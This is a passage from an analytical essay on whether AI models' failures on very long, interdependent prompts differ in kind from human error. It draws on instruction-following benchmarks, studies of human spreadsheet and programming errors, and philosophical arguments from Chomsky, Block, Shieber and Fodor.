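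On these assumptions, the second premise is correct. Every model has a limit on how long a prompt it can handle, and cutting the error rate tenfold raises that limit about tenfold.

The formula makes strong assumptions, though. Two models could both meet 99% of 1,000 requirements on average. One might make exactly ten mistakes in every answer and so never produce a perfect one, while the other might get everything right in 99 answers out of 100 and everything wrong in the remaining one. The formula describes neither model. It also assumes that p is fixed, but p may fall as the prompt gets longer.

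### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a good check on independence. The benchmark has 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four variants, which have the same logic but different names, layouts or details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each variant.

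The last column below, calculated from the single-try scores, shows what the 16-try score would be if all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
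| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Small differences in accuracy grow into large ones over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen tries must be correct. But every model gets all sixteen right much more often than it would if its errors were independent, because its errors keep falling on the same questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong. Its chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row is 97.5%, and its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries is 97.9%, both close to its chance on a single try.

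Errors on different variants are much closer to independent. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four variants were independent, it would pass 77.4% of families, and it passes 80.5%. So a model's failure on one question is only weak evidence that it will fail on a near copy, but it is some evidence that other models will fail on the same question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and models rarely failed on the other three.

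Extra reasoning made models more consistent, mainly on text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high rather than low effort, its 16-try score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Mistakes in perceiving images caused about three-quarters of all wrong answers, which suggests that a model may have trouble checking its own drawing against a long list of requirements.

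These are separate questions, not requirements within one prompt, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably do better than 97.8% on ordinary requirements. If it did no better, and its errors were independent, half its answers to a prompt with 31 requirements would contain a mistake. The researchers also gave the original question of each family to four people with pen and paper, who were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that stayed in the benchmark. That figure overstates human accuracy, because a question stayed in only if at least three of the four had solved it, and they didn't have to answer the same question repeatedly.

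### More text and the same problem

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length by taking problems that models could solve when short and inserting up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the facts and the question that followed. The problems covered school mathematics, general knowledge, coding, and adding up three numbers from a list of fifty. The padding was either essays, blank space, or text masked so that the model could not attend to it. In the masked version, the model worked from the same words as in the short problem, with only the distance between the facts and the question changed.

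Ten thousand English words are roughly 13,000 tokens, so the 15,000-token condition is the closest to the imagined prompt. With that much masked padding, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B lost 24 points on the sums, where it had scored 97%, and 16.5 points on coding. Mistral 7B, also a small model, lost 19 points on the sums and 10.4 on coding. In separate tests that required copying out the problem word for word, the models could usually still find everything. Mistral's score on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of essays rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt.

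The larger commercial models of the time declined less. With 15,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums or coding, but lost 8.5 points on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 gained 8.6 points on school mathematics. Claude lost 38.8 points on general knowledge, but its results need some caution because its published figures for the sums and coding are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

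More recent work also suggests that 10,000 words is not much text for a current model. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had a program write an encyclopedia of an invented universe and asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, about facts in it. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. This shows that the models could find a fact, but the results for Llama and Mistral show that a model can do that and still fail to use the fact.

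*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between length and number. The researchers gave 16 models lists of 2 to 2,000 small items, such as film reviews, and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive reviews. All the models had judged every item correctly on its own. They gave the right total less often as the lists got longer, and with 1,000 or more items no model was right more than 40% of the time.

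They then padded each item with sentences about green grass and blue sky, which more than doubled the length of the text. For a given number of items, success barely changed. Across all tests, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length almost disappeared.

The padding experiment did not include the most expensive models or extremely long inputs. Requiring an exact total is also a strict test, since one misjudged review usually makes the total wrong. Still, for prompts of around 10,000 words, the amount of text seems to matter least of the three kinds of growth.

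### More requirements

Adding requirements can lower a model's accuracy even when the requirements are unrelated. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested this with instructions that each tell the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, where no replacement affects any other. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 95% of the replacements correctly when given 37 or 38 instructions, and did worse with more.

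The best-known test of large numbers of requirements is a little more natural. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's summary, the best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. Some models declined steadily from the start as the number of words increased, while the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly flawless up to a certain number and then deteriorated quickly.

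That result is out of date. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize kept lengthening the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half the words on a 2,000-word list, and Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% at 5,000. Past that point, it sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

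The limit rose about tenfold in a year, which is the kind of progress the second premise predicts. But 99% of 5,000 words still leaves about 50 missing. An average GPT-5.5 report at that length therefore failed by the standard of the original argument, which requires the answer to be right in every detail.

Models do much worse on stricter tests. Eliav combined different kinds of rules, including word counts, forbidden words and exact closing lines, and once there were 80 rules, none of the five models followed them all in any answer. But even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect answer to 80 rules less than 2% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the models follow individual rules poorly.

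In *When Instructions Multiply*, a follow-up to their earlier paper on the "curse of instructions", Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether pⁿ predicts such results. They kept the task the same and added up to ten compatible instructions for a piece of writing, or up to six for a piece of code. When they measured how often a model followed each instruction on its own and multiplied the rates, the prediction for ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they measured each rate with the other nine instructions present, the product was off by only two points. Multiplying therefore works, but an instruction's p depends on what else is in the prompt.

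Models can follow a coding rule far less often when other rules are added. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, and 20% of the time when five others were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules required a license notice, a block of legal text with long lines, which could explain much of the drop. If so, the two requirements were interdependent, and the models met one at the expense of the other.

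The same thing seems to happen with image models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) cites a 2024 test, ConceptMix, in which their success rate fell from 83% with one concept to 8% with seven. If each concept had kept its 83% chance and errors had been independent, 27% of the seven-concept pictures would have been right.

### Five thousand words or seven rules

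Vasileva gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules for writing a short text, and a program checked whether they followed each rule. The rules included avoiding a letter, using an exact number of paragraphs, and making each sentence longer than the last. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 41% of the time on average and followed all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven.

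In Arize's test, the same GPT-5.5 put about 99% of 5,000 words into a business report. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since Arize gave credit for each word and Vasileva's half-way mark requires a perfect answer. But GPT-5.5 met only 80% of Vasileva's rules even when each one counted separately. Some of her results also reflect a limit on how much a model could write. When she raised it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second.

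The main difference is probably in the rules themselves. A model can include the word "revenue" at any convenient point, and nothing it writes later can undo that. A rule that no word may appear twice applies to every word, so the model can break it at any point. In Vasileva's results, compliance with rules of this second type fell the most as the number of rules grew, while compliance with simple rules, such as including a given word, fell little. *ComplexIF* (2026) found a similar split in conversations over several turns. Models satisfied 90.6% of ordinary requests, such as keeping up a persona, but only 37.5% of precise ones, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Most requirements in an image prompt are closer to the ordinary kind, which is a reason not to apply Vasileva's numbers directly to the fox and raven example.

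She also measured which errors go together, using a coefficient that is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. It averaged only 0.07, but it was 0.50 for the rule that fixed the number of sentences and the rule that fixed the first letter of each sentence. A text with the wrong number of sentences will usually break both. Models given five attempts at the same prompt gained only about two-fifths of what they would have gained from independent attempts, which matches the persistent errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

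The result for vision was very different. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also had ten models pick out items in computer-generated scenes according to several rules, and the coefficient was 0.89. Models that misread the scene failed on nearly everything, while models that read it accurately lost almost nothing as rules were added. For a task like that, pⁿ is badly wrong, and it is more useful to ask whether the model understood the scene at all.

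### What the lines add

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about interdependence, because the researchers deliberately kept it low. Kutomanov's rules can't interact. Harada and colleagues left out conflicting instructions. Vasileva's program discarded every set of rules that no text could satisfy.

When the program drew four rules at random, it rejected about 32% of the sets as impossible. When it drew twelve, it rejected about 98%. Four rules make 6 pairs and twelve make 66. If each pair had the same independent chance of clashing, a 32% rejection rate at four rules would imply a chance of about 6% per pair, and therefore a rejection rate of 98.6% at twelve. If each rule, rather than each pair, had the same independent chance of making a set impossible, the rate at twelve would have been about 69%. Two data points can't establish a law, and the program also caught some conflicts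 among more than two rules. But the rejection rates fit the pair-based estimate well, which suggests that conflicts can build up quickly in a prompt that nobody has designed to avoid them.

Even when a prompt can be satisfied, dependencies between its parts can rule out most of the otherwise acceptable combinations of choices. Suppose a prompt asks for 1,000 objects, and there are three reasonable ways to draw each one. If the objects are independent, an artist can consider them one at a time, with three options for each and 3,000 in total. If every choice can affect every other, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 478 digits. A sensible artist wouldn't search through them all, but would place the large objects first and fit the small ones around them. This takes planning that independent objects don't require.

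How well models cope with added constraints depends greatly on whether each constraint applies to only one part of the document. *LIFT* (2026) tested models on documents in which each section had its own constraints, keeping the number in one section fixed while adding more to the rest. With each addition, success in that section fell by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Kimi K3, another leading model, was almost unaffected. The leading models' advantage did not carry over to tasks in which every constraint applied to the whole document.

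The second premise therefore holds for some long prompts and not for others. If the ten thousand words describe a hundred separate areas of a large painting, the job is about a hundred small jobs, and the best models of 2026 already do each one almost as well when the other areas are filled in. If a sentence on the last page can move an object described on the first, the work can grow much faster than the word count. It is still the same kind of work, since 499,500 pairs differ from 10 only in number, but a model could get ten times better at long lists without getting ten times better at the reader's prompt. To measure progress on such prompts, researchers need tasks that add connections between requirements while the length stays about the same, as some logic puzzles do.

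## Whether people can follow a prompt of any length

The third premise, that people have limits too, conflicts with Alexander's 2025 remark about what a smart human can do. He sounded less impressed by human reasoning in his 2022 reply to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten. He put Marcus's questions for GPT to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with 63% for GPT-3, and wrote that most adults make similar mistakes unless they concentrate. Both remarks can be true if a "smart human" is a capable adult who is paying full attention. It is still unclear how long a prompt such a person could follow, given paper and time.

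### Fifty objects and an eraser

Alexander's readers argued about this in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One took his claim to mean that somebody could list 50 objects, say how they relate, and expect any person to draw the scene correctly. The artist might run out of space or put an early object where a later one had to go, but could fix that with an eraser and a few more tries. Another reader disagreed, saying they couldn't draw even one or two of the objects. They also thought that after a few relations it could become hard to find an arrangement that satisfied them all. A cat on a cow on a ball on a house would be easy, but most scenes would not be so simple.

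Poor drawing skills matter little here, since a person could show that they had understood the prompt by placing labeled boxes on a plan. Finding the right arrangement is a more serious problem, and being able to erase and redraw boxes only partly solves it. A prompt that gives a relation for every pair of 50 objects contains 1,225 relations, and moving one object to repair one relation can break any of the 48 others that involve that object.

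A third reader thought Alexander had exaggerated only as much as people do when they say a laptop can perform any computation. A laptop has finite memory and will break within a century, and a person would die before finishing a long enough prompt, but we usually ignore such limits when we describe what either can do. Linguists make a similar distinction between competence, what someone's knowledge allows in principle, and performance, what they actually do.

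The comparison with a laptop is a good answer to the objection that people don't live forever, but it leaves out how rarely a laptop makes a mistake. That reliability lets it take billions of steps and still reach the right answer. A person who makes a mistake once in fifty steps will almost never get through a thousand without one, no matter how long they live. Whether they can still finish correctly depends on how many of their mistakes they find and fix.

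### How much people can consider at once

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed a wide range of experiments and concluded that people can keep three to five chunks in mind without help, with an average of about four. A chunk is a group of items already linked in a person's long-term memory. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

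Researchers still disagree about how many units working memory can hold. An older estimate was seven, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compared a four-unit model with a seven-unit one in five experiments. The difference hardly matters for a prompt with a thousand requirements, because both numbers are far smaller than that.

More importantly, the limit appears only under special conditions. Cowan excludes tests in which the material stays visible while people recall it, because they can then reuse the same few places in memory. Someone with a prompt on the desk can do this too. The limit therefore restricts how much of the prompt a person can consider at one time, but we can't infer from it how long a prompt they can follow.

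When people exceed the limit, they tend to remember the items but confuse which one belongs where. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people memorize lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. With longer lists they made more mistakes, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing a word that wasn't on it. DALL-E 2 similarly drew the right colors on the wrong objects. This similarity gives Alexander's working-memory analogy some support, though the two kinds of mistake could have unrelated causes.

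People are also limited in how many variables they can relate to each other at once, even when they have nothing to memorize. Halford and colleagues (2005) studied this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* They showed bar graphs of invented data to 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading this type of data. The participants had to complete a description so that it matched the graphs. An easy description might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each additional variable changes the size of the effect described so far.

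Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers separated complexity from length, according to the method section quoted in *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory"?* (Raemon, 2019). For example, they compared one three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems that had the same total number of bars and a similar amount of text. Most tests of AI models on long prompts lack this control. The sample was small and the task was unusual, but the participants were experts and had all the information in view.

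*Planning Following Stroke*, a paper on how brain injury affects planning, describes two ways people get around this limit. A person can split a task into steps and do them in turn, or combine several variables into one. Speed depends on distance and time, for instance, but a driver can read it as a single number from a dial. The driver then temporarily can't see how the three are related, since the dial alone doesn't show how the speed would change over a longer distance. An artist can also treat the fox and his newspaper as one object when placing them in a cathedral. If a later page puts a parrot on the fox's shoulder, the artist has to consider the fox and the newspaper separately again.

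Nested clauses provide similar evidence. In "The fox that the raven that the parrot hated sat on read a newspaper", a reader has to keep the fox and the raven in mind until reaching their verbs. Many linguists hold that grammar allows any amount of such nesting. *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analyzed 119 real examples from seven European languages and found that writers never went deeper than three levels and that speakers almost never used multiple nesting of this type.

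A writer can usually avoid the problem by moving the clauses to the end: "The parrot hated the raven that sat on the fox that read a newspaper." But people limit even this easier construction. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, each further level is about one-seventh as common as the one before, up to the fourth or fifth. These figures describe what people choose to say and write, so they don't show how much a patient reader with a pencil could work out. They suggest that people cope with complicated material partly by rearranging it, which may be hard to do with a ten-thousand-word prompt.

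### Mistakes made with the instructions at hand

Programming and spreadsheet work are closer to following the ten-thousand-word prompt, because people do them with written instructions and can correct their work as they go. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects many measurements of error rates in both. In four large collections of code inspections from industry, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines had errors. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone on spreadsheets made mistakes in an average of 3.9% of cells.

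Even rates that low matter because a spreadsheet often calculates one cell from another, which carries mistakes forward. If a final figure depends on 100 cells and each has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of them is wrong. Auditors and other inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use and found errors in 94% of them.

People also overlook requirements that the instructions state plainly. In an experiment by Panko and Sprague, participants read that crews of two would build two walls of different types, working three eight-hour days on each. Omissions made up 53% of all errors. In almost every omission, participants left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day. Panko blames overloaded memory and regards the large number of omissions as an anomaly caused by the wording, though that wording was only two sentences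 long.

Panko cites several studies in which inexperienced people made only about twice as many errors as experienced ones. If so, experts could follow prompts roughly twice as long as ordinary people could without making a mistake, before any checking.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

An experiment from the 1980s comes closest to testing people on a long interdependent prompt. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, about 3,000 words long, for part of an imaginary missile-defense system. Each program had to test up to 100 radar points against 15 geometric conditions, combine the results according to a 15-by-15 table, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. A mistake in one condition could change the final decision.

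The students could reread the specification, consult books and ask questions by email. They received 15 sets of test data with the correct answers, and each finished program had to pass 200 further tests before the researchers accepted it. On average, the students spent about 5 hours reading, 16 hours designing and writing the program, and 27 hours testing and debugging.

The researchers then ran each program on a million random cases and checked 241 results in every case. The average program failed in 0.07% of cases, and the worst in just under 1%. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 contained 45 faults in total. Some were slips, such as typing *i* instead of *j* in one place. Others came from incomplete reasoning. For example, more than one student remembered that three points are in line if they form an angle of 180 degrees but forgot that the same is true at zero degrees.

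Of the 27 students, 21 failed to get every detail right, which is strong evidence that not every smart person can do this reliably. But six apparently followed 3,000 words of interdependent instructions without a mistake, and nearly all the others came very close. The 27 programs ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, so the group left at most about five faults per thousand lines, compared with 19 to 37 in the industrial inspections. The people and the counting methods differed, but the gap fits the obvious explanation that testing had already removed most of the students' mistakes.

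The students also tended to go wrong in the same places. Based on the programs' failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if they had failed independently. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison used limited precision.

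The researchers were looking for this result. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program and letting them vote, assuming that different programmers would make different mistakes. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun to experiment with the method again.

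The specification was 3,000 words long, less than a third the length of the imagined 10,000-word prompt. If the chance of a flawless program fell at a constant rate with each added word, the success rate would drop from six in 27 to less than one in a hundred at 10,000 words. More time and testing could raise that figure, and more connections between distant parts could lower it. None of these experiments gave anyone 10,000 words of interdependent instructions, but the results make it reasonable to expect that a person following that many would make a mistake.

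### Finding and repairing mistakes

People can correct only the mistakes they notice. They are usually right when they write a formula or a line of code, but they are much worse at finding the mistakes they do make. In nine experiments that Panko summarizes, more than 1,000 participants found an average of 60% of the errors in spreadsheets. His 2016 paper gives a rate of 20% to 40% for a single person inspecting code. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gave a higher range for individuals, 40% to 60%, and 70% to 80% for groups.

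Many of these experiments used errors that researchers had planted, but people do about as well with natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that unaided inspectors found 54 of 97 errors that other people had made. Two programs designed to flag errors were almost useless. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), even a group that checks every cell catches only about 80% of errors.

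Repeated checking can compensate for a low detection rate if each check is equally likely to find any given mistake. If a person gets 2% of 1,000 requirements wrong, each check finds 60% of the remaining mistakes, and no repair causes a new one, three checks reduce the 20 initial mistakes to about 1.3 on average.

| Number of checks | Average mistakes left | Chance of a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
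| 0 | 20 | almost zero |
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 81% |

On these assumptions, a careful and patient person could complete the thousand-requirement prompt. But some real mistakes are harder to find than others. In a study Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Three of the errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and nobody found all 14. If the same share of the 20 mistakes were that hard to find, an average of at least 2.5 of the hard ones would remain after five checks, and the chance of a perfect result would be at most 8%.

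Omissions are especially hard to find because what is on the page can look right, as when an artist draws the fox well but forgets the parrot. Comparing the picture with the prompt line by line should help more than looking at the picture again. Panko describes a study in which students solving mathematical problems sometimes checked their work without suspecting a mistake. In these routine checks, the students often found errors they had missed when they searched because something seemed wrong.

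The programming students also had checks that didn't rely on their judgment. A test with a known answer can expose a fault that the programmer would never have suspected. These tests probably did more to make their programs so reliable than unusual care while writing did.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A person and a model should both be able to reread the prompt at any time. If the person can make notes and sketches, the model should be able to write out its reasoning and keep drafts. Paper is more than a convenience, since even the clerk in Alan Turing's account of computation needed somewhere to write.

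A fair comparison also has to give the person and the model the same number of tries. One reader on Astral Codex Ten recalled that their father, late in his career, made more than 100 sketches to get something right. It would be unfair to compare his final version with a model's first attempt, or to let a judge pick the best of a model's ten pictures when the person gets only one try.

Time is harder to equalize, because a model can produce in minutes what takes a person a week. The simplest rule is to let both work until they submit a final answer, and to report the time and cost. Both should get the same outside help. If a judge tells the person which requirements are still unmet, or supplies tests with known answers as Knight and Leveson did, the model should get that information too. A program that checks the model's work is fair if the person can also use one.

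The judge should score the first complete draft and the final version separately, requirement by requirement. A person and a model might both get 2% of the requirements wrong in a first draft, but the person might then fix nearly all of their errors while the model keeps repeating its own. Scoring only the first drafts would miss this difference, and scoring only the final versions would hide most of the person's initial errors.

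The evidence supports the third premise, since people make mistakes at lengths well below ten thousand words. But their final results depend heavily on correcting those mistakes, which the premise leaves out. A critic of AI could therefore accept that people make mistakes and still argue that people can keep correcting a long piece of work in a way that models can't.

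## What would count as a difference in kind

If people can keep correcting a long piece of work and models can't, that matters in practice, but it is a difference in kind only if no increase in resources could remove it. People who claim such a difference mean at least four things: that models have a fixed ceiling, that people hold rules models lack, that models retrieve stored cases where people work things out, or that models and people work differently inside. A system can match people by one of these standards and differ by another, so evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the others.

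### A ceiling that no model passes

The sentence "every model breaks at some length" can mean that each model has its own breaking point, or that there is one length at which all models break. The first can be true without the second, just as every whole number is smaller than some other number but no number is larger than all the rest. Both are true of trees, since each tree has a top and there is a height that no tree reaches. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quoted by one of Alexander's readers, was making the second kind of claim when he compared AI's successes to climbing a very tall tree and reporting progress toward the moon.

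Let s(L, R) be the chance that a model with resources R meets every requirement in a prompt of length L.

- Each model has a limit: for every R, there is some L at which s(L, R) is below 1%.
- There is a fixed ceiling: there is some L at which s(L, R) is below 1% for every R.

Anything that makes occasional mistakes has some limit on the length of prompts it can handle reliably. But if more resources keep pushing a model's error rate toward zero, that limit keeps rising. Only a fixed ceiling that more resources can't raise would be a difference in kind, and most of the examples people offer are evidence only that a limit exists.

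A claim that models can't handle prompts beyond a specific length is easy to refute, because a single model that handles a longer one disproves it. For example, a 2025 claim that the limit for Arize's word lists was 500 words would have been disproved by May 2026. It is much harder to test the claim that a limit exists at some unspecified length. Researchers could give models more and more resources and check whether the longest prompt they can handle stops growing. Even if it did, that generation's training methods might be the cause. Settling the question would take a mathematical proof about what a given design can compute.

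A limit can also keep rising, but too slowly to be useful. If each doubling of computation let a model handle one more requirement, a model that could handle 30 would need 970 doublings to handle 1,000. It would have no ceiling by the definition above, but in practice it could never handle the longer prompt.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky faced a similar problem with language, where people seem to know rules that they can't fully apply. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he separated competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which is how the speaker actually uses it. His theory described an ideal speaker who has no memory limits, is never distracted and makes no mistakes.

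Someone who has learned to carry digits can in principle add numbers of any length. They will probably make a mistake somewhere in a sum with a hundred columns, but the rule they learned has no length limit. This is the most sensible reading of Alexander's remark that a smart human can complete a prompt of any complexity. The corresponding claim about models is that they have no such rule and succeed only within the range of their training examples.

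A person who applies the rule for addition but sometimes slips should make different mistakes from a system that has memorized sums. A person who slips on 1% of columns gets 90% of ten-column sums right and 37% of hundred-column sums. A system that has memorized every sum of up to three digits gets all of those right and fails at four digits. The person should also improve with more time, recognize many of their wrong answers, and do about as well with unusual numbers as with common ones. If a model shows the same pattern as the person, there is as much reason to think it has learned the rule as there is for the person. If its mistakes depend on how familiar the material is and persist however often it rechecks, the evidence that it has learned the rule is weak.

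Asking for the same thing in another form also helps. Image models kept setting clock faces to ten past ten, so one of Alexander's readers asked instead for code to draw a diagram of a watch showing 3:20. Claude got it more or less right. ChatGPT's diagram was wrong, but it did not show ten past ten, and the accompanying text made clear that 3:20 was the intended time. At least for ChatGPT, then, the problem seems to have been drawing the time rather than understanding the request.

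The usual reply to Chomsky is that human competence is an idealization. Nobody has observed a person nesting clauses without end, and Karlsson's real examples go no deeper than three levels. Another of Alexander's readers complained that Chomsky had unfairly changed the standard from performance to competence. This reader suspected that neural networks may be a better description of what people do than a perfect rule with some errors added.

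Idealizing is legitimate, as when physicists ignore friction, but we have to idealize people and models alike. If we ignore a person's tiredness, distractions and eventual death, we should also ignore the limit on how much text a model can take in and the randomness in its choice of words. A critic can then still argue that the model has no underlying rule, but needs to support this with evidence about how the model gets its answers rather than the length at which it fails.

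### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent can depend on how it gets its answers. He imagined a machine that converses by typing with a human judge. Its programmers first list every exchange that two people could type in an hour, then keep only those in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them all on what one person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

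The machine's list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. That person may do well, but we can't tell from the games how good they are at chess.

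Block thought a system could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because of that difference. In his view, his table is not intelligent because it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he loosely linked to general principles of learning and problem-solving but admitted he could not define. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that his argument is unsound because the machine's shortcomings lie in its linguistic behavior, not in its internal processes.

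Nobody could build the table. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a memorizing machine could sustain a conversation. He assumed that each English word carries about five bits of information, so each further word multiplies the number of conversations to store by 2⁵, or 32. At 200 words a minute, a conversation carries 16.7 bits a second. A machine that can store N bits therefore runs out after log₂(N)/16.7 seconds.

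For N, he took a store billions of light-years across that holds one bit in every Planck volume, which is far smaller than an atom. It runs out after 37 seconds. Making it ten times wider adds about half a second. The machine also can't reply until a signal has crossed the store, which cuts the 37 seconds to about 27. A store a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimeter, lasts 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

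Shieber concludes that the memorizing machine is no objection to a conversational test of intelligence. Block could answer that he was asking what the concept of intelligence includes, and that an impossible machine can still show that. For long prompts, Shieber's arithmetic is more useful than this dispute. At five bits a word, there are about 10¹⁸ plausible twelve-word prompts, and the number of plausible ten-thousand-word prompts has more than 15,000 digits. If a system can handle a newly written prompt of that length, its behavior alone is enough to show that it isn't looking up the whole answer.

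One of Alexander's readers applied the same reasoning to real models. Another reader had argued that neural networks and the rule-based programs of the 1960s could both reduce any problem to lookup if they were allowed to grow without limit, and that people make this allowance only for the networks. The first reader replied by setting a limit, based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution should need no more than 10¹⁷ parameters. That many parameters can't store an answer to every possible task as long and difficult as the ones such an AI would have to handle, so a model that did those tasks would have to do something other than recall answers.

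This is a good argument, but it shows only that the model doesn't store every case. A model too small to do that could still rely on a vast number of shallow tricks like those in ELIZA, an early chatbot. ELIZA fits in about 200 lines of code and has no table of conversations, yet it can respond to sentences nobody has typed before. It searches the sentence for ranked keywords, so that "father" takes priority over "everybody", and fills in a template without understanding what a father is.

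### Systematicity

Some systems fall between a full table and a general procedure. They store fragments and combine them only in familiar ways. Such systems would lack a property that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn described in 1988 and called systematicity. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematicity follows if the mind builds thoughts out of parts according to rules, since the same parts and rule produce both sentences.

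Nothing in the neural networks of the 1980s guaranteed systematicity. One could train a network to handle one sentence and not the other, so if a network handled both, that was an accident of its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network designed so that it had to be systematic would just be another way of running a rule-based system.

A systematic model can make mistakes, but if it draws an astronaut riding a horse correctly 60% of the time, it should draw a horse riding an astronaut correctly about 60% of the time too. A model that scores 95% on one and 25% on the other has the same average but isn't systematic. The 2024 results for DALL-E 3 are evidence that it isn't systematic, because people judged that its images matched the prompt more often when the prompt was made of phrases that are common in books.

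A reversed scene may be harder to draw as well as harder to understand, which complicates the comparison. Marcus complained about pictures of a tree on top of a monkey in which the tree grew out of the monkey. A reader who got the same result with a rose bush and a dog could not think of a picture that would clearly be right. Asking for labeled boxes on a plan instead of a picture would remove most of this problem.

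### Potemkin understanding

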